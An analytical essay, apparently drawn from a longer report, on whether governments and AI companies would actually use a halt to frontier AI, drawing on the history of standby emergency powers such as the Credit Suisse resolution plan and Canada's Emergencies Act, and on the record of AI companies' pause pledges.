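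Bessent had argued that America could not pause because China would not. A verified agreement with China would answer that objection but might not satisfy Trump, who also said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Trump was rejecting cooperation on the technology in general. But inspectors cannot verify a halt unless both countries open their data centres, so the same attitude would block the verification that is supposed to make a halt possible.

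A halt that bound both countries would leave the United States ahead, at least at first, so the United States could want to stay ahead and still agree to one. But a halt would end any hope of extending that lead.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Regular exchanges could help the two governments reach similar estimates of the risk, which would make a joint halt easier to agree on later. But sharing warnings doesn't oblige either government to stop anything, and it doesn't let either one count the other's chips.

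During the September summit, Xi publicly called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. In November he called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to want the leading country restrained, so Xi's words are weak evidence that China would admit inspectors. Before the summit, Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (2026) described both leaders as seemingly uninterested in slowing down. Still, a US official who says China would never accept limits is assuming something nobody has tested with a serious offer.

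### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

Some of the people with the most to lose have asked for a slowdown anyway. Dario Amodei called for one in September 2026, backed by other AI leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had made a similar request in July. They were a minority, since Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by the end of September, but many signatories presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

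In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. These employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their doubts are a reason to think the danger is greater. Opposing a model's release is a much weaker position than wanting a halt, though, because a company can keep training models and using them internally.

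The executives want a slowdown that also binds their rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, that the company will not slow development on its own. In his reading, Anthropic also plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to. This is consistent with Gan's model of three racing companies, and it leaves the decision to governments. In the United States, the president could impose a common slowdown but had refused to.

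Investors do not seem to have expected a halt. Anthropic's prospectus told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its chief executive had asked for a slowdown two months before the sale. Buyers still paid more than the company's expected price range, as Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Some may have thought that a slowdown would be brief, or would hurt Anthropic's rivals just as much. But people who thought a long halt was likely would hardly have valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The buyers were like the people in Kydland and Prescott's example who build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them.

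### A higher price that someone might still pay

The growth in revenue, debt and share ownership is strong evidence that stopping frontier AI costs much more than it did in 2023, but much weaker evidence that nobody would stop. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in the same week that Trump ruled out brakes on AI, during a quarter in which the company lost more than $10 billion. A pause costs far less than a halt, but OpenAI's shows that financial pressure doesn't always prevent a company from interrupting its training.

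Carrying on also has risks. Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. The Bank of England was worried about the technology as well as the debt, and said recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control. It also noted that financial firms increasingly rely on the same technologies and suppliers. That reliance makes a halt more disruptive, but it also means one misbehaving model could damage many banks at once.

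Company accounts don't show how much damage a halt would prevent. Assume that the cost of a halt has risen as fast as the two companies' revenue, which has grown nineteenfold since 2024. If the damage has grown as much, officials need no more evidence of danger to justify a halt than they did then. If it has only doubled, the probability of that damage must be more than nine times as high.

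## The historical record of standby government powers

Past emergencies offer some evidence about whether officials would accept the consequences of a halt. Legislatures have long created standby powers, which stay inactive until someone invokes them. Some governments have invoked theirs in an emergency and others have not. At least one such power seems to have worked without ever being used.

### Why unused powers are hard to count

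*A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists the extra powers that US law makes available in a national emergency and when officials have invoked each one. In September 2019 the center counted 136 of these powers, 13 of which only Congress could activate (Brennan Center, 2019). A later edition lists 137 that a president can activate alone and 13 more that require Congress. Presidents had never used most of the powers available to them, according to Causes' *U.S. Presidents Have Extraordinary Power During National Emergencies*.

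Many standby powers would go unused even if officials never hesitated, so disuse doesn't by itself show that governments are reluctant to use them. If each power covered an emergency with a 2% chance of happening in any given year, about 55% of the powers would not have been needed even once after 30 years.

A standby power can go unused because no emergency came, because one came and officials chose not to use the power, or because its existence was enough to prevent or calm the emergency. Only the second case suggests weak resolve, and even then officials may have found a better tool. A count of unused powers does not separate these cases.

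Frequent use can mislead as well. Goitein (2020) writes in *Emergency Powers, Real and Imagined* that President Trump had declared seven national emergencies "before a real one", the COVID-19 pandemic. He declared one of them in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund, when illegal crossings were near a 40-year low. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this." *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes this as a break with a tradition of presidential self-restraint. The law did little to prevent it, because a president may invoke powers unrelated to the declared emergency. In Goitein's example, a president declares an emergency over a crop blight and then lets officials requisition private ships.

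Presidents are not generally reluctant to use emergency powers. Trump readily used one to get something he already wanted. In 2026 he did not want a halt to AI, and a power that was easy to invoke would not have changed that.

### Britain's emergency law and COVID-19

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations in a catastrophe. The government chose not to use it for COVID-19, although the pandemic looked like the occasion for it. Instead, ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a public health law from 1984, according to a UK Parliament committee. They also asked Parliament for a new law, the Coronavirus Act 2020, which it passed in four sitting days.

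The 2004 Act would have exposed ministers to more scrutiny because they would have had to renew their powers about once a month. The coronavirus bill, as Sinclair notes, originally gave them two years. Lent (2020), in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*, suggested that this difference explained why ministers chose the bill over the Act. Moosavian, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, and two colleagues argued that the law best suited to the purpose had been used the least, for reasons that "should not be tolerated". Another UK Parliament committee was not convinced that the Act had been unusable, and thought ministers could have relied on it briefly while Parliament examined the new bill properly.

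The government has a reasonable defence. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* explains that the pandemic required changes to public services that might have to last for some time, and that existing health law was too narrow to make them. Professor King told a UK Parliament committee that making these changes through emergency regulations would have been difficult, and that renewing the regulations every month would have been "even more untenable". One section of the new Act created the legal basis for the furlough scheme, which paid for 11 million jobs. A commission at the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute, later rejected the idea that the 2004 Act would generally be suitable for public health emergencies.

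Whichever side is right, ministers were willing to act. They closed much of the economy, which few peacetime governments have done. They did not use one power because they could get what they wanted with less trouble by using others.

The case suggests a difficulty in drafting a law on halting AI. Monthly renewal and close scrutiny protect the public against abuse, but they also give officials a reason to look for another law. If that law is as effective, the main loss is oversight. In the United States in 2026, officials who wanted to act against an AI company already had such an alternative in export controls. Without an effective alternative, the safeguards could discourage officials from acting at all.

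### The refugee directive that Europe revived

The European Union adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It lets member states protect a large group of displaced people at once, without first examining each person's asylum claim. Those people receive a residence permit and access to work, housing, healthcare and schooling, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts*.

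For more than 20 years nobody received this protection. ICMPD's *The war in Ukraine and the renaissance of temporary protection* describes three failed attempts to invoke the directive: in 2011 after the Arab Spring, in 2015 and 2016, and in August 2021 after the Taliban took Kabul. Nearly a million people, mostly Syrians, reached Greece in 2015, according to the EU Migration Law Blog. Some scholars concluded that the directive was a dead letter, and in 2020 it was due for repeal, as the Lowy Institute noted.

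Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March, the European Commission proposed using the Temporary Protection Directive, and member states agreed unanimously two days later, according to PISM's *EU Weighs Lessons of the Temporary Protection Directive*. Millions of Ukrainians received protection, which EU governments have since extended.

Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) blame much of the earlier inaction on how the EU makes the decision. Invoking the directive requires a proposal from the Commission and the votes of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. In 2015 Greece and a few other countries wanted help, but they could not form that majority on their own, and other governments would have taken on new duties by voting with them. In 2022 refugees were arriving in several countries at once. Ukrainians could also enter the EU without visas for short stays, so leaving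 the directive unused would hardly have kept them out.

Politics mattered at least as much as procedure. Westlund and Chernenko, in *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated*, find that governments justified activating the directive mainly by appealing to solidarity, humanitarian need and political responsibility towards Ukraine. The voting rule had not changed since 2015, but governments felt differently about Ukrainian refugees and the country they were fleeing.

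This is the best historical evidence against giving up on an unused power. In January 2022, anyone judging by two decades of inaction would have predicted that the directive would never be used. But the Syrians who needed it in 2015 did not get it. A power that officials invoke in some emergencies but not others is of limited use against a danger that may come only once.

### What the Credit Suisse plan contained

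The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 is probably the closest precedent for an unused AI off switch, because officials had a detailed plan, had rehearsed it and had reached the point where it was supposed to apply, but did not use it. The plan came out of the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued large banks with public money because letting them collapse seemed worse. Governments then developed an alternative called resolution, in which regulators take charge of a failing bank, keep its essential services running and make its investors pay for the losses. The G20 endorsed an international standard for resolution in 2011.

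The main tool is bail-in. Regulators cancel the bank's shares and turn some of its bonds into new shares, so the people who lent the bank money become its owners. The bank no longer has to repay those bonds, and its capital rises by the same amount without taxpayer money. For this to work, the largest banks must sell enough suitable bonds in advance.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had prepared the following steps for the weekend of 18 and 19 March, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally:

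1. Cancel all of Credit Suisse's shares, together with its riskiest bonds, known as AT1, which had a face value of about 16 billion Swiss francs.
2. Convert all of its bail-in bonds, worth more than 50 billion francs, into new shares.
3. Appoint new managers.
4. Give the bank access to 100 billion francs of central bank loans, guaranteed by the government.
5. Reopen on Monday 20 March with core capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets.

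FINMA had been preparing to restructure Credit Suisse for months. In early October 2022 a journalist's tweet set off rumours about the bank, and customers soon withdrew more than 100 billion francs. FINMA began drafting the legal order for a restructuring in the middle of that month, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). In November it practised valuing the bank with live data alongside American and British regulators. By March it needed five days to carry out a resolution, down from seven to ten.

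The final run began on 15 March, when the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, ruled out investing more. FINMA sent near-final documents to foreign regulators that Saturday morning. By Sunday, FINMA judged that the bank was no longer viable because it was running out of cash, so the equivalent of an AI off switch's trigger had been met.

### Why the authorities chose a merger

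That Sunday the authorities announced that UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, would buy Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, whereas a resolution would have left them with nothing. Holders of AT1 bonds lost their entire investment, but holders of the 50 billion francs of bail-in bonds took no losses. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. It also issued an emergency decree denying shareholders of both banks a vote on the deal.

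The authorities had rejected nationalisation early on, so they had to choose between the merger and the resolution. They gave several reasons for preferring the merger.

The first reason was contagion. Several American banks had failed in the previous two weeks, and the Swiss National Bank and the finance ministry feared that wiping out so many bondholders could spread the panic. They also doubted that customers would trust a rescued Credit Suisse on its own. The bank had met its legal capital requirements throughout the run, so customers were evidently worried about something else, and a capital ratio of 44% might not have brought them back. A takeover by a bank that people trusted dealt with that worry.

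There were also legal risks, because Americans held a large share of the bail-in bonds and exchanging them for shares counted as a sale under US securities law. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission thought it would be hard for the bank to prepare the required disclosures over a weekend. FINMA had a solution that it expected to comply with the law, but nobody had tried it on a bank of this size. FINMA also regarded resolution as a last resort, to be used only if no other measure would stabilise the bank equally well. FINMA (2023) said the merger was the fastest way to calm the situation and carried less risk.

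Others were less worried about contagion. Representatives of 13 large investors told the Financial Stability Board that they had generally expected bondholders to take losses and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank. Most of the people interviewed by a Swiss expert group also thought a global crisis was much less likely than the National Bank and the ministry did. These people were speaking some months later, when markets were calm, and would not have been held responsible if they were wrong.

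### What the official reviews concluded

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the episode showed its approach to resolution was sound, because the plan gave the Swiss an alternative they could have carried out. Foreign regulators confirmed that they had been ready to support it. The Board's evidence that the plan was ready is detailed and convincing, even though the Board was reviewing its own standard and could be expected to judge it favourably. It is harder to establish whether anyone would have used the plan.

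FINMA told the Board that it would have ordered a resolution on 19 March if the merger talks had failed. Resolution was ready that day, but the authorities were also keeping temporary public ownership and even a forced merger in reserve. After 79 hearings, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) found it unclear which of these they would have chosen, so nobody can say with confidence whether they would have used the resolution power.

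The plan may still have helped. Preparations such as the up-to-date valuation were also useful for the merger. The authorities rejected some of UBS's conditions, which is easier for a negotiator with an alternative. But UBS may have guessed how reluctant they were to use the plan, and the reviews do not establish how much the plan affected the price.

The parliamentary committee was harsher about the years before the crisis. In 2016 the Financial Stability Board recommended that governments back the large source of cash a rescued bank needs, and other major financial centres quickly introduced such a facility. The Swiss government did not agree on the outline of a law until 2022, so it had to create the facility by emergency decree in March 2023. The bill was still before parliament when the committee reported in December 2024. The committee linked such delays to resistance to stricter banking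 rules, which politicians feared would make Swiss banks less competitive.

Some of this looks like complacency. In 2017 the government downgraded the failure of a major bank in its risk register, from an event expected every 3 to 10 years to one expected every 10 to 50. Between 2015 and 2022, the only safeguards the register listed were the rules for banks too big to fail. Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). But the committee did not find that having a plan had made officials relax. Worries about competitiveness explain the delay in the cash facility at least as well as complacency does.

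FINMA and the committee disagree about how resolute FINMA was in those years. FINMA says it went to the limits of its legal powers, with 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. The committee points out that FINMA repeated some requests for years and very rarely issued formal orders. FINMA also allowed Credit Suisse's parent company an accounting adjustment that made its capital look healthier. Without the adjustment, the parent's reported capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% by the autumn of 2022, far short of the legal minimum, and FINMA might have had to demand more capital much earlier. An authority that can change how its own trigger is measured can avoid a confrontation without openly refusing to act.

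Officials also held back because using a safeguard would have shown the public how bad things were. The government planned a special meeting on the emergency cash facility for 4 November 2022, then cancelled it, partly because Credit Suisse feared the public reaction. The bank declined emergency loans three times that autumn, partly because it would have had to disclose them. In December the finance minister and the head of the National Bank publicly backed the bank's new strategy while their staff prepared for its possible failure. Similarly, a government that halts an AI model because it may be dangerous reveals that concern to investors, customers and rival states, which gives it a reason to wait a little longer.

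The merger did what it was meant to do. Markets calmed, Credit Suisse repaid its government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August. But Switzerland cannot repeat it. An expert group quoted in finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power* observed that no other large Swiss bank is left to take over UBS. In September 2025, FINMA (2025) judged that it could put UBS through a bail-in but that the bank's emergency plan could not yet be carried out. If UBS fails, officials may have to use a plan that they avoided using on Credit Suisse, a smaller bank.

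For AI, the equivalent of the UBS merger might be a company's agreement to withdraw one model or to pause for a few weeks. Officials would have good reasons to prefer that to a halt, and sometimes they would be right. The Swiss could tell within days whether customers had stopped withdrawing their money, but a government that accepted a milder measure against a dangerous AI system might not learn whether it had worked until it was too late to try the stronger one.

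### American banks in the same month

The United States has a power similar to the Swiss one, the orderly liquidation authority, which Congress created in 2010. It lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wind up a large financial company whose failure would threaten the whole system. In March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. Signature Bank failed the same weekend, but the orderly liquidation authority was not used in either case.

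The orderly liquidation authority does not cover banks with insured deposits, which the FDIC closes under older law. It could in principle have applied to Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, but that company went through ordinary bankruptcy. Listing the authority among the standby powers that went unused during the banking crisis would therefore wrongly suggest a failure of resolve.

The government instead used an exception to the normal rules on bank failures because it feared that the run would spread. The exception allowed it to protect deposits above the insured limit, but shareholders and unsecured creditors still took losses. According to the Financial Stability Board, the American authorities had relatively little planning information about these banks and very little time.

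The Swiss set aside a detailed plan, while the Americans closed the banks despite having a poor one. One likely reason is that the FDIC closes failed banks regularly and its staff know from experience what happens next, whereas FINMA would have been the first regulator to bail in a bank of global importance. The comparison is imperfect because Credit Suisse was bigger and far more international. But it suggests that officials use a power more readily when they have used it before, which supports ControlAI's proposal for regular shutdown drills.

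### The European Central Bank's unused promise

Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank (ECB), is the standard example of a power that worked without being used. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro, and demanded high interest rates to lend to them. On 26 July Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. In September the ECB published the terms of OMT, which allowed it to buy a country's short-term government bonds without a preset limit, provided that the country had accepted a European rescue programme and its conditions.

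No country applied, and the ECB bought nothing under the programme. The economists Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza later estimated that the announcements lowered yields on two-year Italian and Spanish government bonds by about two percentage points. Yields on two-year German and French bonds did not change, so a general improvement in the markets is unlikely to explain the fall.

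The promise worked partly because the danger depended on what investors believed. When investors fear that a government will default, they demand higher interest, which makes a default more likely. Once they believed that the ECB would step in, interest rates fell and the governments became safer borrowers. Investors also had good reason to believe the promise, because the ECB can create as many euros as it needs and had a strong incentive to preserve its own currency.

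An AI off switch would lack both advantages of the ECB's promise. Trusting the government to stop a model does not make the model less dangerous unless companies respond by taking more care. A government that gains from its AI industry also has less reason to use the switch than the ECB had to carry out its promise.

The ECB could use bond yields to measure each day how much investors believed it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share prices of AI companies, and Anthropic's valuation in November 2026 suggests investors saw little chance of a long halt.

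The calm after 2012 meant that the ECB never had to carry out its implied threat to stop buying the bonds of a country that broke the programme's conditions. Stopping during a panic might have caused the default that the programme was supposed to prevent, so the ECB might have had reason to abandon the threat when the time came, a problem known as time inconsistency. The programme's success is good evidence that people believed the ECB would buy bonds, but it is no evidence that the ECB would have stopped.

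### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's government, by contrast, used its power under the Emergencies Act and has spent years defending the decision. The 1988 Act replaced the War Measures Act, which let the cabinet give itself exceptional powers just by proclaiming that a war, invasion or insurrection existed. Under the new law, the government must consult the affected provinces before declaring a public order emergency, and it must have reasonable grounds to believe that threats to Canada's security have created a national emergency. The emergency must also be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

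In January 2022 truck drivers and others protesting against COVID-19 restrictions filled the centre of Ottawa and stayed for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge, which carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States, worth more than $390 million a day, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026). Tow-truck drivers refused to help remove vehicles. On 14 February police at Coutts, Alberta, seized 14 firearms, and prosecutors charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder.

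Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Act the same day, the first time it had ever been used. The government banned assemblies likely to breach the peace and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the blockades. It gave up the powers after nine days, when the protests were over.

Judges and investigators have disagreed about whether this was lawful.

| Date | Who decided | Conclusion |
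|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Public Order Emergency Commission, an inquiry that the Act requires | The government met the legal standard |
| January 2024 | Federal Court | There was no national emergency, and the decision was unreasonable |
| January 2026 | Federal Court of Appeal, three judges | The government acted unreasonably and beyond its legal powers |
| October 2026 | Supreme Court of Canada | Agreed to hear the government's appeal |

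The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) also found that the measures violated the protesters' freedom of expression and their protection against unreasonable searches. Its reasoning matters for any law with a trigger. The court accepted that judges should defer to ministers on whether to use the Act once its conditions are met. But whether the conditions are met is an objective question, and judges can check the evidence.

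The evidence did not satisfy the court. Canada's security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade did not meet the legal definition of a threat to national security. A senior official asked for another assessment on 14 February, but nobody had prepared one by the time the government acted. The Act requires a threat of serious violence. The court refused to count economic harm as violence and gave little weight to speculation about what might happen if the protests continued. Police had cleared most of the blockades under ordinary law, including the one at the Ambassador Bridge the day before the proclamation. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by a lawyer who had assisted one of the challengers, concludes that the episode was a local failure of policing.

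The government argues that the judges relied on hindsight, and that their approach "neuters the Act" and will leave future governments unable to respond to a crisis. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the cases, replies that courts must ensure governments do not use such powers arbitrarily (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). Both may be right, because a strict reading of the conditions prevents abuse but also makes an honest official more hesitant to use the powers.

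An AI halt would be harder to defend in such a court than the use of the Emergencies Act was. The Canadian ministers could point to blocked bridges and seized guns. Officials who halted AI development in time would mostly be relying on test results and predictions about systems that had not yet hurt anyone, and the company would bring its own experts to dispute that evidence. Officials could expect to lose unless the law made a defined level of risk, rather than actual harm, the trigger for a halt.

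The risk of losing in court did not stop Trudeau's government, however. The first ruling against it came almost two years after the protests had ended. Courts can act faster than that, and an AI company ordered to halt would immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which people whose accounts were frozen for a few days had little chance to do. The company could also afford better lawyers than they could.

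### What separates use from non-use

| Power | What officials did | Easier tool at hand | Who would bear most of the cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, 2020 | Passed it over | Older health law and a new Act | The public, but it bore similar costs anyway |
| EU directive, 2015 | Passed it over | National asylum systems | Countries that had received few refugees |
| EU directive, 2022 | Used it | National asylum systems, at risk of being overwhelmed | All member states |
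| Credit Suisse resolution plan, 2023 | Passed it over | Merger with UBS | Shareholders and bondholders around the world |
| Outright Monetary Transactions, 2012 | Announced it, never needed it | None of similar strength | The ECB and the countries accepting its conditions |
| Canada's Emergencies Act, 2022 | Used it | Ordinary policing, as judges later found | Protesters |
| US national emergency, 2019 | Used it | Asking Congress, which had refused | Programmes that lost funding to the wall |

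Governments' use of standby powers seems to depend more on whom the disruption hits than on how severe it is. Lockdowns disrupted British life far more than frozen bank accounts disrupted Canada's, but the British government still imposed them. Canada's measures fell on a fairly small group and helped carmakers, border towns and people living in central Ottawa. The Credit Suisse plan would have hit already nervous investors in many countries. A halt to frontier AI would be more like the Swiss case because its costs would fall on large companies, their lenders and millions of small shareholders.

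In two of the cases where officials left a power unused, an easier measure achieved most of what they wanted. But in Canada the government used its emergency power even though ordinary policing was clearing the blockades. Ministers act on what they believe will work in the time they have, so an easier tool makes restraint more likely only if they trust it. With AI, they might trust the easier tool too much, because a minister loses nothing by accepting a company's assurance that it has fixed a problem.

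Legal risk seems to affect which power officials choose more than whether they act. British ministers chose laws that subjected them to less scrutiny, and the Swiss preferred a deal that avoided untested questions of American law. The Canadian government took a legal risk and has so far lost in two courts. American officials considering an AI halt would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, so they would face more legal risk than any of these governments did.

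Blame may be the most important factor, but it is the hardest to observe. The state had pushed for the merger between the two banks, but it still looked like a business deal. A resolution would have been FINMA's own act. In Canada, doing nothing had become the risky choice. Manitoba's premier had demanded immediate federal action, Alberta's government had asked for equipment and staff, and the US president had raised the blockades with Trudeau. In Europe in 2022, the decision was unanimous, so every government shared responsibility for it.

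When officials in Canada and Europe used their powers in 2022, the harm was already visible to voters, who could see lorries on Parliament Hill and families crossing the Polish border. Leaders who did nothing would have faced blame the same week. An AI halt would ideally come before any such harm. If it succeeded, the officials who ordered it could never prove that they had prevented anything, while the damage done by the halt itself would be obvious. The record therefore gives some support to MIRI's expectation that a "warning shot" could create the will to act, but much less to the hope that forecasts alone could do so.

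### How the choice of cases could mislead

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. People write about a power when officials refuse to use it in a famous crisis or use it controversially. Powers that went unused because nothing happened, or that officials used competently and without complaint, attract little attention.

A different selection of cases could support the opposite conclusion. Lawfare describes leaders across the Americas, including those of Ecuador, Honduras and the United States, who increasingly rely on emergency measures to get around their legislatures. It treats Canada, where judges pushed back, as an exception. Someone who studied only those cases would worry about an AI off switch being used too often, perhaps against companies that had offended a president.

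Routine stops are also missing. Aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft, food inspectors close kitchens, and stock-market circuit breakers automatically suspend trading when prices fall far enough. Few people think of these as emergency powers because officials use them so often. Including them would make governments look much more willing to stop profitable activity, at least for short periods and under rules known in advance.

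Seven cases are also too few to show which factor matters most. Even if disruption, easier tools, legal risk and blame are each scored only yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, more than twice the number of cases. The judgements in the table are debatable too. For example, one could class the Credit Suisse plan as partly effective, though unused, if it strengthened the authorities' bargaining position with UBS.

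The biggest difference between these cases and an AI off switch is that none of the powers was meant to do what MIRI wants the switch to do. Canada's emergency lasted nine days, and the Swiss decision took a weekend. None of these governments had to stop a growing industry for years while a rival state watched for signs of cheating. The cases are better evidence about the first decision to act than about whether a government would keep a halt in place.

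To test resolve better, researchers could start with the powers rather than the crises. For each power in the Brennan Center's guide, they could list every event since its creation that met its conditions and record how often officials used it. They would need to judge which events qualified without knowing what officials had decided. They could then estimate how often American officials leave a power unused when its conditions are met, which they cannot learn from a count of unused powers.

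## The record of AI companies' promises to pause

A pause pledge is a company's published promise to pause if a stated condition is met. AI companies were making these pledges years before any government considered ordering them to stop. The examples below also include two related policies, a promise to help a rival and a clause that lets a company relax its own rules.

| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | Arguably met? | What became of it |
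|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI | OpenAI | Yes, by 2026 | OpenAI kept competing |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic cannot provide | Anthropic | Not while the promise stood | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company cannot keep a severe risk below its own limit | Each company | No company is known to have said so | Companies wrote their own policies, which they can revise |
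| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Probably | No known use |

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that a race to build AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

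OpenAI's promise goes further than a pause, since it would have the company use its staff and computers to help a competitor. It is also very easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful and is close to success, and it can decline to help if it judges that any one of these conditions is not met.

By 2026 Anthropic was a plausible candidate. Its founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, its revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, and it expected AI to speed up its own research dramatically. OpenAI could argue that Anthropic was not clearly ahead, or that nobody could put Anthropic's chance of success above one half, but it is not known to have made either argument or to have said publicly whether any rival met the condition. OpenAI's board did approach Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, during the leadership crisis that followed its dismissal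 of Sam Altman, but Dario Amodei turned it down.

### The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's exception for rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case.

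The Seoul commitments could in principle have spared any company from having to stop alone, because rivals signed the same text. But they let each company choose its own threshold and judge whether it has crossed it, and no regulator checks these decisions. A company that sets a high threshold has promised very little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as capable enough to need extra protection against biological misuse, and then released them with that protection. The commitments allow this because they require a company to stop only when protection fails, and no signatory is known to have admitted such a failure.

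By April 2025, OpenAI had added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The exception matters because the framework also requires safeguards even during development for systems that reach a "Critical" level of capability.

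Rivals have arguably already met this condition. OpenAI first treated a model as high-risk for biology in July 2025, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights trail the leaders by only months. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. OpenAI is not known to have used the exception, and using it without an announcement would breach the policy. Still, the clause lets OpenAI lower its own standards because a competitor has been careless. The Charter promised nearly the opposite response, although to a careful competitor.

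### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. If a model reached a stated capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready. Otherwise, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

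The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe. Later versions allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

The first serious test of such a promise came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Because these safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not need to pause. In a post explaining its later change of policy, Anthropic (2026) says the old promise pushed its staff to develop better filters. This is evidence that the promise to stop gave the company a reason to take more care in advance, rather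 than making it complacent.

But Anthropic had also been changing its rules. In October 2024 it disclosed several small breaches of its policy, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Another set was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the breaches posed minimal risk. A new version of the policy, published the same day, doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

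The change of May 2025 is harder to dismiss. In the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, which a theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was making a sensible correction or weakening the standard to make it easier to meet.

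| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept the promise, made testing less frequent and less prescriptive |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the threshold for automated AI research in two, dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
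| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
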